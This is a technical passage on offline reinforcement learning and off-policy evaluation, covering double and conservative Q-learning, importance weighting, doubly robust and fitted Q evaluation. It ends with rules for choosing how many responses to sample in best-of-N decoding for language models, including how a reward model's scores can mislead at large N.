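Most of the policies discussed so far make one decision per person. A doctor treating a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, makes repeated decisions, and each treatment changes the patient's condition at the next decision. Offline reinforcement learning chooses policies for such problems from recorded sequences of decisions, called episodes. The context at each step, which now depends on earlier actions, is called the state.

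The plug-in rule then needs a prediction of all future reward, not just the next one. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected sum of rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy from then on. A discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1 can make later rewards count for less. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, looks for the $Q$ of the best policy. After seeing a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, it makes the update

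$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

### How one maximum feeds the next

The update takes a maximum over noisy estimates, so the winner's curse occurs at every step. Suppose an episode has 20 decisions with ten treatments each. Every treatment has a true value of zero and leads to the same next state, and each estimate adds an independent error with a standard error of 0.1. At the last decision, the highest estimate is 0.154 too high on average. The update passes this overestimate back to the previous decision, where another maximum adds 0.154. At the first decision, the overestimate is about 3.1, or 1.4 with a discount factor of 0.9.

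The overestimate causes no regret in this example because all policies are equally good. It can cause regret when only some actions lead to noisy choices. Suppose a doctor can discharge a patient, which is worth exactly 0.1, or keep the patient and choose among the ten worthless treatments. The highest treatment estimate exceeds 0.1 in 82% of logs, so the plug-in rule usually keeps the patient, and its expected regret is 0.082. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) notes that such overestimation can persist throughout training.

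### Double Q-learning

The remedy that van Hasselt proposed in *Double Q-learning* in 2010 is a form of sample splitting inside the update. The algorithm keeps two estimates, $Q^A$ and $Q^B$, and updates each with different experiences. To update $Q^A$, it finds the best next action according to $Q^A$ but takes that action's value from $Q^B$:

$$Q^A(s,a)\leftarrow Q^A(s,a)+\eta\,\big(r+\gamma\,Q^B(s',a^*)-Q^A(s,a)\big),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}Q^A(s',a').$$

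In the discharge example, splitting the data raises each standard error to 0.141, but the estimated value of the selected treatment is right on average. That estimate exceeds 0.1 in only 24% of logs, and the expected regret falls to 0.024. Unlike sample splitting after a search, this correction can change the policy, because the corrected value is compared with the values of other actions at the previous step.

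The method can also underestimate the value of the next state. Suppose that state offers two treatments worth 0 and 0.2, and each half of the data estimates them with a standard error of 0.2. The better treatment has the higher estimate in a given half 76% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.15. The ordinary maximum over all the data averages 0.22, which is closer to the true 0.2. Van Hasselt proved that the algorithm still finds the optimal policy in the long run if it stores values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state.

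In van Hasselt's tests, double Q-learning did well in some settings where overestimation made ordinary Q-learning perform poorly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-Learning* adapted the idea to a neural network that plays Atari video games. The adapted algorithm overestimated less, which made it play several games much better.

An online agent can try an overestimated action and learn from the result, but an offline learner can't. If the log has no rows for an action, both of double Q-learning's estimates for it are extrapolations, and two networks of the same kind may make the same mistake. Double Q-learning can't correct a mistake that both networks share, and neither can any other use of a second sample.

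### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address the actions that the log rarely contains. Their method keeps the usual fit to the data but adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions the new policy would take and raises those of actions in the log. With $y(s,a)$ for the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, each round minimizes the average over logged states of

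$$\alpha\Big(\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)-\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big)+\frac12\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a)-y(s,a)\big)^2.$$

If $Q$ is a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}-1\Big).$$

In the log where the rare action B makes up 1% of rows, B has a fitted reward of 0.8. With $\alpha=0.003$, B's value under the policy "always B" falls by $0.003\times99\approx0.30$, to 0.50. The value for "always A" stays at almost exactly 0.60, so A ranks higher.

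The reduction, averaged over the policy's own actions, is $\alpha$ times the chi-squared divergence, which InferenceTimePessimism also penalizes for language models. In a sequence, the updates carry this penalty back to earlier steps, as they do overestimates. Without discounting, a penalty of 0.01 at each of 20 steps lowers the policy's value at the start by 0.2. Policies that depart from the log many times are therefore penalized more than those that depart once.

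Kumar and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is large enough, then with high probability the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value in any logged state. The simplest version of the proof assumes that values are stored in a table and that the log includes every action in every state. The $\alpha$ it requires falls as the log grows, but a fixed $\alpha$ keeps penalizing rare actions no matter how many times they appear in the log.

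On many benchmark tasks, policies learned with conservative Q-learning earned two to five times the reward of those from earlier offline methods. On several datasets of recorded human actions, it was the only offline method tested that beat simply imitating those actions. These scores come from running the policies, so they show that the policies improved even though the method deliberately underestimates their value.

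### Importance weights multiply

Importance weighting avoids fitting $Q$, but an episode's weight is the product of the ratios at all its decisions. Suppose the logging policy decides whether to treat by flipping a coin each time, and we want to evaluate the policy "always treat". An episode that matches this policy has weight 2 after one decision and about a million after 20, and every other episode has weight zero.

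The effective number of episodes measures how much information remains. It is roughly the number of logged episodes divided by the average squared weight. The table gives it for a log of 10,000 episodes.

| Decisions per episode | New policy always treats | New policy treats 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,600 |
| 10 | 10 | 6,800 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 4,600 |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 200 |
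| 250 | Practically 0 | 0.6 |

Even a policy that differs slightly from the coin flip becomes impossible to evaluate this way after a few hundred decisions. The size of the difference at each decision can matter more than the number of decisions. In one comparison in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019), longer episodes made estimates ten times less accurate, and a comparable increase in the difference between the policies made them a hundred times less accurate.

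### Doubly robust estimates for sequences

Jiang and Li extended the doubly robust estimator to sequences in 2016. As in the one-step formula, it starts from the model's prediction and adds weighted corrections, but now there is one correction per decision. Let $\hat V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$ be the predicted value of a state, and let $\rho_t$ be the product of the probability ratios up to decision $t$. The estimate is the average over episodes of

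$$\hat V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\rho_t\,\big(r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big),$$

with $\hat V(s_{T+1})=0$. Each bracket compares the prediction made before a decision with the reward that followed plus the prediction for the new state.

Suppose the coin-flip log has two decisions per patient, survival earns a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. The model predicts 0.8 for "always treat". One patient receives both treatments but looks worse after the first, so the prediction drops to 0.7. The first correction is $2\times(0.7-0.8)=-0.2$. If the patient survives, the second is $4\times(1-0.7)=1.2$ and the episode's total is 1.8. If the patient dies, the second correction is $-2.8$ and the total is $-2.2$. A patient who doesn't receive the first treatment has zero weight at both decisions and contributes only the initial prediction of 0.8.

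If $\hat Q$ is right, every bracket averages to zero, whatever the weights. If the weights are right, the predictions cancel between successive steps and only the weighted rewards remain. This makes the estimate doubly robust, but its weights still multiply from step to step. Voloshin and colleagues explain that even an accurate model leaves some noise, because the next state is partly random and the weights magnify that randomness. A weighted version of the estimator self-normalises the weights at each step.

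Kallus and Uehara replace the product $\rho_t$ with the ratio of how often the new policy and the logging policy reach a given state and take a given action there. This is enough if the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Suppose the new policy treats 60% of the time, the logging policy treats 50% of the time, and treatment doesn't affect the next state. The weight at the twentieth decision is then at most 1.2, while the product can reach $1.2^{20}\approx38$. However, the analyst has to estimate these ratios, and if every possible history leads to a different state, they equal the original products.

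### Fitted Q evaluation

Developers who can't safely try every finished policy on patients or robots have to choose among them from the log. The main plug-in method for this is fitted Q evaluation. It fixes the policy $\pi$, starts with $\hat Q_0=0$, and repeatedly fits a model $\hat Q_k$ to the targets

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s',a').$$

The estimated value of the policy $\pi$ is the average prediction over the first states of the episodes. The targets use the actions that $\pi$ would take, so the updates don't maximize over the estimates. Systematic model error can still build up from step to step.

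Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a fresh evaluation helps. They trained 256 policies for each of several simulated control tasks, including robot arms and a humanoid that navigated by sight. A quarter of the policies imitated the logged actions, half imitated them while favouring those with high estimated values, and a quarter maximized estimated value with no constraint to stay close to the logged actions.

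The value estimates produced during training were too high on every task. On the humanoid tasks, they made the unrestricted policies look best when they were the worst. Fitted Q evaluation used the same data but greatly reduced the overestimation and ranked the policies better. For the two groups that stayed close to the log, its rank correlation with the true values was above 0.9 on most tasks, where 1 means a perfect ranking. The best of the five policies it ranked highest was often nearly as good as the best of all. It still did a poor job of ranking the unrestricted policies on the humanoid tasks, so keeping policies close to the log also makes it easier to choose among them afterwards.

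### Does the doubly robust estimate choose better?

Voloshin and colleagues tested importance weighting and doubly robust estimation, which Paine and colleagues did not. They compared 33 estimators in eight environments, from small grids to an Atari racing game, but measured only the error in estimated value, not rank correlation or regret. No estimator was the most accurate in every condition. A hybrid of fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation came within 10% of the lowest error in 30% of conditions, compared with 24% for fitted Q evaluation alone and 5% for the best pure importance-weighting method. Doubly robust methods helped most when the model was badly misspecified or the log was long, and could be worse than the plain model when the environment was random or the logging probabilities were unknown.

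Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a simulator of sepsis treatment to test policy selection. Patients had 1,440 possible states, and doctors could combine three treatments in eight ways. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death. The log contained 10,000 episodes of up to 20 random decisions, and the candidates were 96 policies from neural networks with different settings.

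A fixed policy would match five random decisions in a row only once in $8^5=32{,}768$ attempts, so for importance weighting Tang and Wiens gave each policy a 1% chance of deviating from its preferred action. The rank correlations were:

| Estimator | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Simulation with a fitted model of patients | 0.66 |
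| Weighted doubly robust, using fitted Q evaluation | 0.64 |
| Value estimates from training | Below 0.3 |

Ranking the policies by the doubly robust estimate worked less well than ranking them by either of the two methods it combines. Choosing its top policy sometimes led to a regret above 0.5, while fitted Q evaluation and weighted importance sampling had the lowest regret. With every method, the best of the top five policies had almost no regret. Using importance weighting to cut the 96 candidates to 24, then fitted Q evaluation to choose among those, took less computation than running fitted Q evaluation on all 96 and gave regret that was no higher.

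Part of this result may be explained by errors that are shared across policies and so cancel when the policies are compared. The fitted patient model gave nearly every policy a value close to zero, which was far too low for the good ones, yet it still ranked the policies moderately well. Importance weighting relies on different episodes for different policies, so its errors are less likely to cancel. However, the test may understate what doubly robust estimation can do, because Tang and Wiens fitted the auxiliary models and computed the estimates on the same validation data, without cross-fitting.

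### The result depends on the log

A larger benchmark produced less consistent results. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) compared estimators on two collections of simulated control tasks, with 10 to 96 policies per task. In RL Unplugged, the logs covered many situations and the policies had learned from those same logs. In D4RL, the logs came from sources such as random movement or human demonstrations, while the policies had learned separately by trial and error, so overlap was often poor.

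The table gives medians across tasks. Regret is a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. The RL Unplugged regret is for the best of the top five policies, while the D4RL regret is for the top policy alone, so the two columns aren't comparable.

| Estimator | Rank correlation, RL Unplugged | Regret, RL Unplugged | Rank correlation, D4RL | Regret, D4RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
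| Weighted doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Weighted importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Best fitted model of the environment | 0.90 | 0.04 | Not reported | Not reported |

In RL Unplugged, the doubly robust estimate had a smaller median error than the fitted Q evaluation it was built on (24.6 against 27.9), but it ranked the policies less well and did not lead to a better choice of policy. A different implementation of fitted Q evaluation had nearly the same rank correlation, 0.69, but a regret of only 0.11, so details of the fit mattered as much as the type of estimator.

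In D4RL, importance weighting had the largest median error of the five estimators tested but the lowest median regret. When results were averaged across tasks, fitted Q evaluation had the lowest error and regret, so the small differences in this collection don't show which estimator is best. The pattern could also reverse on individual tasks. For a running humanoid in RL Unplugged, importance weighting had a rank correlation of 0.91, while fitted Q evaluation had −0.02 and the doubly robust estimate −0.03.

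Plain fitted Q evaluation chose better policies than the doubly robust estimate in the sepsis simulator and ranked policies better in RL Unplugged, but it had no clear advantage in D4RL. All these tests used estimated logging probabilities, which removes one of the main strengths of doubly robust estimation. They don't show how the two methods would compare with exact probabilities and short episodes.

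### Recent practice

These figures describe methods from 2019 to 2021, and newer networks might rank differently. In October 2026, though, *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* still cited Paine and colleagues and Tang and Wiens as examples of offline policy ranking. Some researchers now report several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) evaluates each treatment policy with a fitted patient model, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. Agreement among them is only partly reassuring, because the doubly robust estimate reuses the predictions of fitted Q evaluation.

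Other papers separate evaluation from selection. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses one fitted value model to help select treatments and trains three new ones to evaluate each resulting policy. As with sample splitting, this does not remove errors that the selection and evaluation models share.

A newer comparison, *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), covers one-step decisions about whom to treat on a limited budget. Estimators with a fitted model picked the best candidate policy more often than importance weighting did under every logging design, but importance weighting had slightly lower regret when there were seven candidates. Importance weighting also chose the candidate that was easiest to evaluate 1.8 to 2.8 times as often as that candidate was best.

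Fitted Q evaluation has its own settings, such as network size and the number of rounds. *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022) points out that choosing them creates another selection problem, which may be no easier than the original. Tang and Wiens got stable results with ten or more rounds in their simulator, where they could check estimates against the true values. Developers who have only a log must tune the evaluator by a criterion they can compute, such as how consistent its predictions are from one step to the next on held-out data. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) tested a criterion of this kind and found that it can rank settings differently from their true errors.

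## Which rule best chooses how many responses a language model should sample?

The doubly robust estimates in the sequential tests relied on estimated logging probabilities and on weights multiplied together over many decisions. Best-of-N sampling avoids both problems because it makes one decision per prompt and a developer can estimate its importance weights without bias. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore use it to compare plug-in, importance-weighted and doubly robust estimates as ways of choosing N.

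In this setting, the developer can sample responses from a model but can't see the probability of each response. A scorer, such as a separate reward model, picks the best of N responses to each prompt. The log contains one ordinary response per prompt and its true reward, for example whether the answer was correct. The candidate values of N are the powers of 2 from 1 to 256, where N = 1 is the unmodified reference model. The developer can't choose N from the winning response's score alone, because a higher score may not mean a higher true reward, a problem called reward overoptimization.

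### Score ranks replace response probabilities

Let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses to a prompt that score below response $a$. Best-of-N has N chances to draw $a$, and $a$ wins if the other $N-1$ responses all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. If no response occurs twice, the importance weight is therefore

$$w_N(a)=N\,u^{N-1}.$$

| Share of responses that score lower | Weight at N = 8 | Weight at N = 64 | Weight at N = 256 |
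|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 34 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 7.9 | 60 | 198 |

The weight never exceeds N, but a large N gives almost all the weight to a few responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that about half of the responses that best-of-64 returns come from the top 1% of scores, where a scorer that is accurate on average can still be wrong.

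Short answers often repeat, so the weight needs a more general formula. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write $F$ for the share of responses that score no higher than a response $a$, and $F^-$ for the share that score strictly lower. Best-of-N returns $a$ with probability $F^N-(F^-)^N$, which is the chance that no sample scores higher than $a$ minus the chance that every sample scores lower. If different responses always have different scores, the reference model's probability of $a$ is $F-F^-$. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the weight, so the developer needs only the responses' ranks to compute it.

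To estimate a rank, the developer draws $M$ extra responses to the same prompt and scores them. These responses need no reward labels. If $L$ of them score below the logged response and none ties with it, the estimated weight is

$$\hat w_N=N\binom{L}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N-1}.$$

The ratio is the chance that the logged response outscores $N-1$ responses drawn from the pool. For $N=3$, if eight of ten extra responses score lower, the weight is $3\times28/45\approx1.87$. Putting the estimated rank of 0.8 into the first formula gives 1.92, and estimates made this way are slightly too high on average. The subset formula is unbiased for any pool of at least $N-1$ responses, so a larger pool only reduces the noise. In a simulation at $N=256$, the doubly robust estimate had 34% more variance with 256 extra responses per prompt than with an unlimited pool, but only 2% more with 4,096.

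### Three estimates and two rules

All three estimates use the same pool for every N. For each set of N responses in the pool, the scorer picks a winner and a fitted reward predicts its quality. The plug-in estimate is the average of these predictions over all such sets. Importance weighting averages $\hat w_N$ times the logged reward. The doubly robust estimate adds $\hat w_N$ times the logged response's residual to the plug-in prediction.

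In the example with a weight of 1.87, suppose the fitted reward predicts 0.7 for the winner and 0.6 for the logged response. The prompt then contributes $0.7+1.87\times0.4\approx1.45$ to the doubly robust average if the logged response is correct, and $0.7-1.87\times0.6\approx-0.42$ if it is wrong. As when the logging probabilities are known, a poor fitted reward adds noise but no bias.

Schweisthal and colleagues also give a version for comparison data. If both responses in each logged pair were sampled independently from the reference model, the same weights can estimate how often a best-of-N response would beat an ordinary one. Their experiments don't test this version, since they use only single responses with known rewards.

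The first selection rule chooses the N with the highest estimated value. The second calculates a lower confidence bound on each candidate's improvement over N = 1. It sets the margins by simulating the errors for all candidates together, much as PoLeCe does for social programmes. It then chooses the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

With unbiased estimates and a long log, the second rule has at most about a 5% chance of choosing an N that does worse than the reference model. This guarantee applies to the average over prompts, so some prompts can still get worse answers. As the log grows, both rules reach the value of the best candidate.

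### A simulation in which high scores mislead

The first test has 24 possible responses. Sixteen ordinary ones make up 96% of the reference model's output and succeed 55% to 85% of the time. The other eight are rare and succeed 5% to 25% of the time, but the scorer rates them 0.65 too high, so two of them outrank every ordinary response. With a small N, best-of-N sampling mostly selects better ordinary responses, but with a large N it usually selects one of the overrated ones.

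Schweisthal and colleagues vary how much the fitted reward overestimates the same eight responses. The table gives the resulting values.

| N | True value | Plug-in estimate, error of 0.4 | Plug-in estimate, error of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.694 | 0.702 |
| 8 | 0.749 | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| 16 | 0.727 | 0.801 | 0.838 |
| 256 | 0.290 | 0.660 | 0.844 |

With an error of 0.4, the plug-in estimate for N = 256 is 0.37 too high but still below the estimate for N = 1. The plug-in rule chooses N = 16, which gains 0.049 over the reference model, while the best choice, N = 8, gains 0.071. With an error of 0.2 or none, the plug-in rule chooses the best N.

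An error of 0.6 hides the decline. With this error, the plug-in rule lost 0.380 on average across 300 runs with 4,096 logged responses each, and it did worse than the reference model in every run. Lower bounds barely helped. The average loss was 0.319, and every run was still worse than the reference model, because the bounds covered only random error and not the systematic error in the plug-in estimate.

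The doubly robust estimate gained 0.069 with the first rule and 0.067 with lower bounds. Importance weighting gained 0.068 and 0.062, and neither method caused harm in any run. The task suited both methods because a wrong choice greatly lowers the true value, which falls by 0.459 between N = 8 and N = 256. With a fitted-reward error of 0.4, the doubly robust estimate for N = 256 had a 95% interval 0.455 wide, compared with 0.377 for importance weighting. The drop is still about four standard errors, large enough to detect with a noisy estimate.

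### A test on mathematics questions

The differences were much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses per question from each of three language models with two to four billion parameters. They used 3,500 questions to fit the reward, 3,973 to choose N and 1,319 to test the choice. In each of 100 runs, they revealed whether one randomly chosen response per question was correct and used the others as the unlabelled pool.

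Each language model had two scorers, a weak one from the OpenAssistant project and a better one from the Skywork series. For Qwen3.5-4B with the weak scorer, the best choice was to sample a single response (N = 1), so a rule could do harm only by choosing a larger N.

| Rule for Qwen3.5-4B with the weak scorer | Runs with harm | Average change in accuracy, points | Median N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always N = 256 | 100% | −1.50 | 256 |
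| Highest plug-in estimate | 100% | −0.28 | 4 |
| Highest importance-weighted estimate | 77% | −0.84 | 32 |
| Highest doubly robust estimate | 73% | −0.82 | 64 |
| Highest doubly robust lower bound | 14% | −0.19 | 1 |
| Highest importance-weighted lower bound | 1% | 0.00 | 1 |

The plug-in rule has the highest harm rate of the five estimated rules, but its average loss is lower than that of choosing the highest doubly robust estimate, because its mistakes are always small. The doubly robust rule chose correctly in about a quarter of runs, but its harmful choices lost about 1.1 points each.

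The plug-in's harm rate of 100% is also less informative than it looks. The estimate doesn't use the revealed label, and its pool contains the same 512 responses every time, so the rule makes the same choice in all 100 runs and its harm rate can only be 0% or 100%. Here it depends on a difference of 0.28 points, or fewer than four of the 1,319 test questions.

The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for all six combinations of scorer and language model. "DR" stands for doubly robust and "IW" for importance weighting.

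| Scorer and model | Always N = 256 | Highest plug-in | Highest DR | Highest IW | DR lower bound | IW lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, Gemma | 4.23 | 4.84 | 4.51 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 3.25 |
| Weak, Llama | −0.51 | 0.33 | −0.09 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Weak, Qwen | −1.50 | −0.28 | −0.82 | −0.84 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Better, Gemma | 23.71 | 23.71 | 22.91 | 21.86 | 20.57 | 16.17 |
| Better, Llama | 15.92 | 15.92 | 15.07 | 13.95 | 14.12 | 8.86 |
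| Better, Qwen | 3.11 | 3.11 | 2.91 | 2.57 | 2.23 | 0.38 |

The plug-in rule beat the rule of choosing the highest doubly robust estimate in all six rows, with an average gain of 7.9 points compared with 7.4. Always using N = 256, which requires no estimates, gained 7.5 points on average. The doubly robust rule beat N = 256 only with the weak scorer.

### Why the biased estimate chose well

The plug-in estimates of value were inaccurate. At N = 256, they were off by 1.3 to 9.7 points, and from N = 4 upwards their 95% intervals almost never contained the true value. But the bias was nearly the same for every N, so most of it cancelled when the rule compared choices of N. The estimates also had almost no random error. For Qwen with the weak scorer, the plug-in interval at N = 256 was 0.1 points wide.

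The doubly robust estimate for the same policy was nearly unbiased, but its typical error was 5.8 points, almost four times the 1.5-point difference between N = 256 and N = 1. Taking the highest of nine such estimates brings back the winner's curse, and the estimates are noisiest for large N.

The plug-in rule also benefited from the way Schweisthal and colleagues fitted the reward, using a curve that converts the scorer's score into a probability of being correct. If that curve had risen all the way, the winner's predicted reward would have risen with N, and the plug-in rule would always have chosen N = 256. It chose 4 for Qwen with the weak scorer, so the curve must fall somewhere at high scores. Fitting the curve to the 3,500 labelled questions had therefore already accounted for some very high scores being misleading. A developer who treats the raw score as the reward doesn't have this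 information and would choose N = 256.

Two other fitted rewards, one based on word frequencies and one on a numerical representation of the text, also gave plug-in intervals that never contained the true value at N = 256. Schweisthal and colleagues report only the accuracy of these versions, not the N each would have chosen.

### Few useful rows at large N

For large N, the log contains little information about the winners. When no response repeats, the average squared weight is

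$$\int_0^1 N^2u^{2N-2}\,du=\frac{N^2}{2N-1}\approx\frac N2,$$

so each doubling of N roughly halves the effective sample size. With 3,973 questions, the formula predicts an effective sample of about 31 at N = 256. The measured figure was about 25, and at N = 512 it was about 10.

With so few useful rows, the doubly robust intervals were too narrow. At N = 256, their coverage was 75% to 90%, below the 95% target. A likely reason is that most residuals are small, and a sample of 25 can easily miss the occasional large one. The narrow intervals help explain why choosing by the doubly robust lower bound caused harm in 14% of runs for Qwen, when the guarantee for long logs allows about 5%. The harmful choices lost about 1.4 points on average, nearly as much as always using N = 256.

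Adding N = 512 to the list of candidates raised the harm rate with doubly robust lower bounds from 14% to 33% for Qwen and from 12% to 24% for Llama, both with the weak scorer. With importance-weighted bounds, the harm rate stayed at 1% and 0%. Their intervals were up to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones at N = 256, and their coverage was 92% to 95%.

Those wide intervals are a disadvantage when the scorer is good. No rule caused harm with the better scorer, so caution could only reduce the gain. Compared with N = 256, doubly robust lower bounds reduced the gain by 3.1 points for Gemma, 1.8 for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. Importance-weighted bounds reduced it by 7.5, 7.1 and 2.7 points, which left Qwen with a gain of only 0.38 points out of a possible 3.11. These figures don't count the compute used to generate responses, which would favour a smaller N.

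A longer log would reduce the conflict between safety and gain. In the simulation, the chance of finding the best N rose as the log grew, and it rose faster with doubly robust estimates than with importance weighting.

### Should the default be one response or many?

Falling back to N = 1 makes sense if large values of N are often harmful. Gui and colleagues tested for this harm in 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses were less accurate than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. With one of these reward models, accuracy was highest at N = 2 and had fallen 5.9 points by N = 32. With three others, accuracy fell as soon as N exceeded 1 and was down 7.6 to 17.1 points by N = 32. In a separate test on GSM8K with four reward models and up to 256 responses, they found no clear decline.

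They therefore use the opposite default, keeping N = 32 unless labelled data show that the top-scoring responses are worse than average. In that case, they use the N that did best on those data. On held-out data, this rule gained 9.2 points in the six bad combinations and 0.85 points on average over all 65. It needs correctness labels for all 32 responses to each calibration prompt, while Schweisthal and colleagues need only one label per prompt.

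Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, are more pessimistic about large N. They scored 10,000 responses to each problem with highly ranked reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the highest wrong score eventually overtakes the highest correct one, at roughly

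$$N^*=e^{D^2/(2S^2)}.$$

Here $D$ is how much higher correct answers score on average than wrong ones, and $S$ is how much larger the standard deviation is for wrong answers' scores than for correct answers' scores. If correct answers score 2 units higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1, the crossover comes at about N = 7 when wrong answers have a standard deviation of 2, and at about N = 3,000 when they have one of 1.5. The two papers can therefore both be right, because a decline that is certain in the long run may begin only at an N far larger than any developer would use.

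Yano and colleagues turn this formula into a stopping rule that needs no labels. For each problem, the rule splits the scores into a high group and a low group, treats the high group as correct, and stops sampling once N passes the estimated crossover, but never before 32 responses. On problems where accuracy declined with N, it beat ordinary best-of-N with fewer samples. But like the plug-in rule, it depends on an assumption about which responses are good, and recorded rewards cannot correct that assumption.

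At the other extreme, a developer could label every sampled response, so that no rewards are missing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses such labels to find the number of responses, N, at which the average true reward stops rising. HedgeTune doesn't give a margin of error for the N it chooses.

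The GSM8K comparison covers one task, three small language models and nine values of N. Policies with neighbouring values of N also behave alike and share much of their bias, which helps the plug-in rule. The rule might not have this advantage when choosing among unrelated policies.

The labels were also exact, since each answer was either right or wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well any of the rules would work with biased user ratings.
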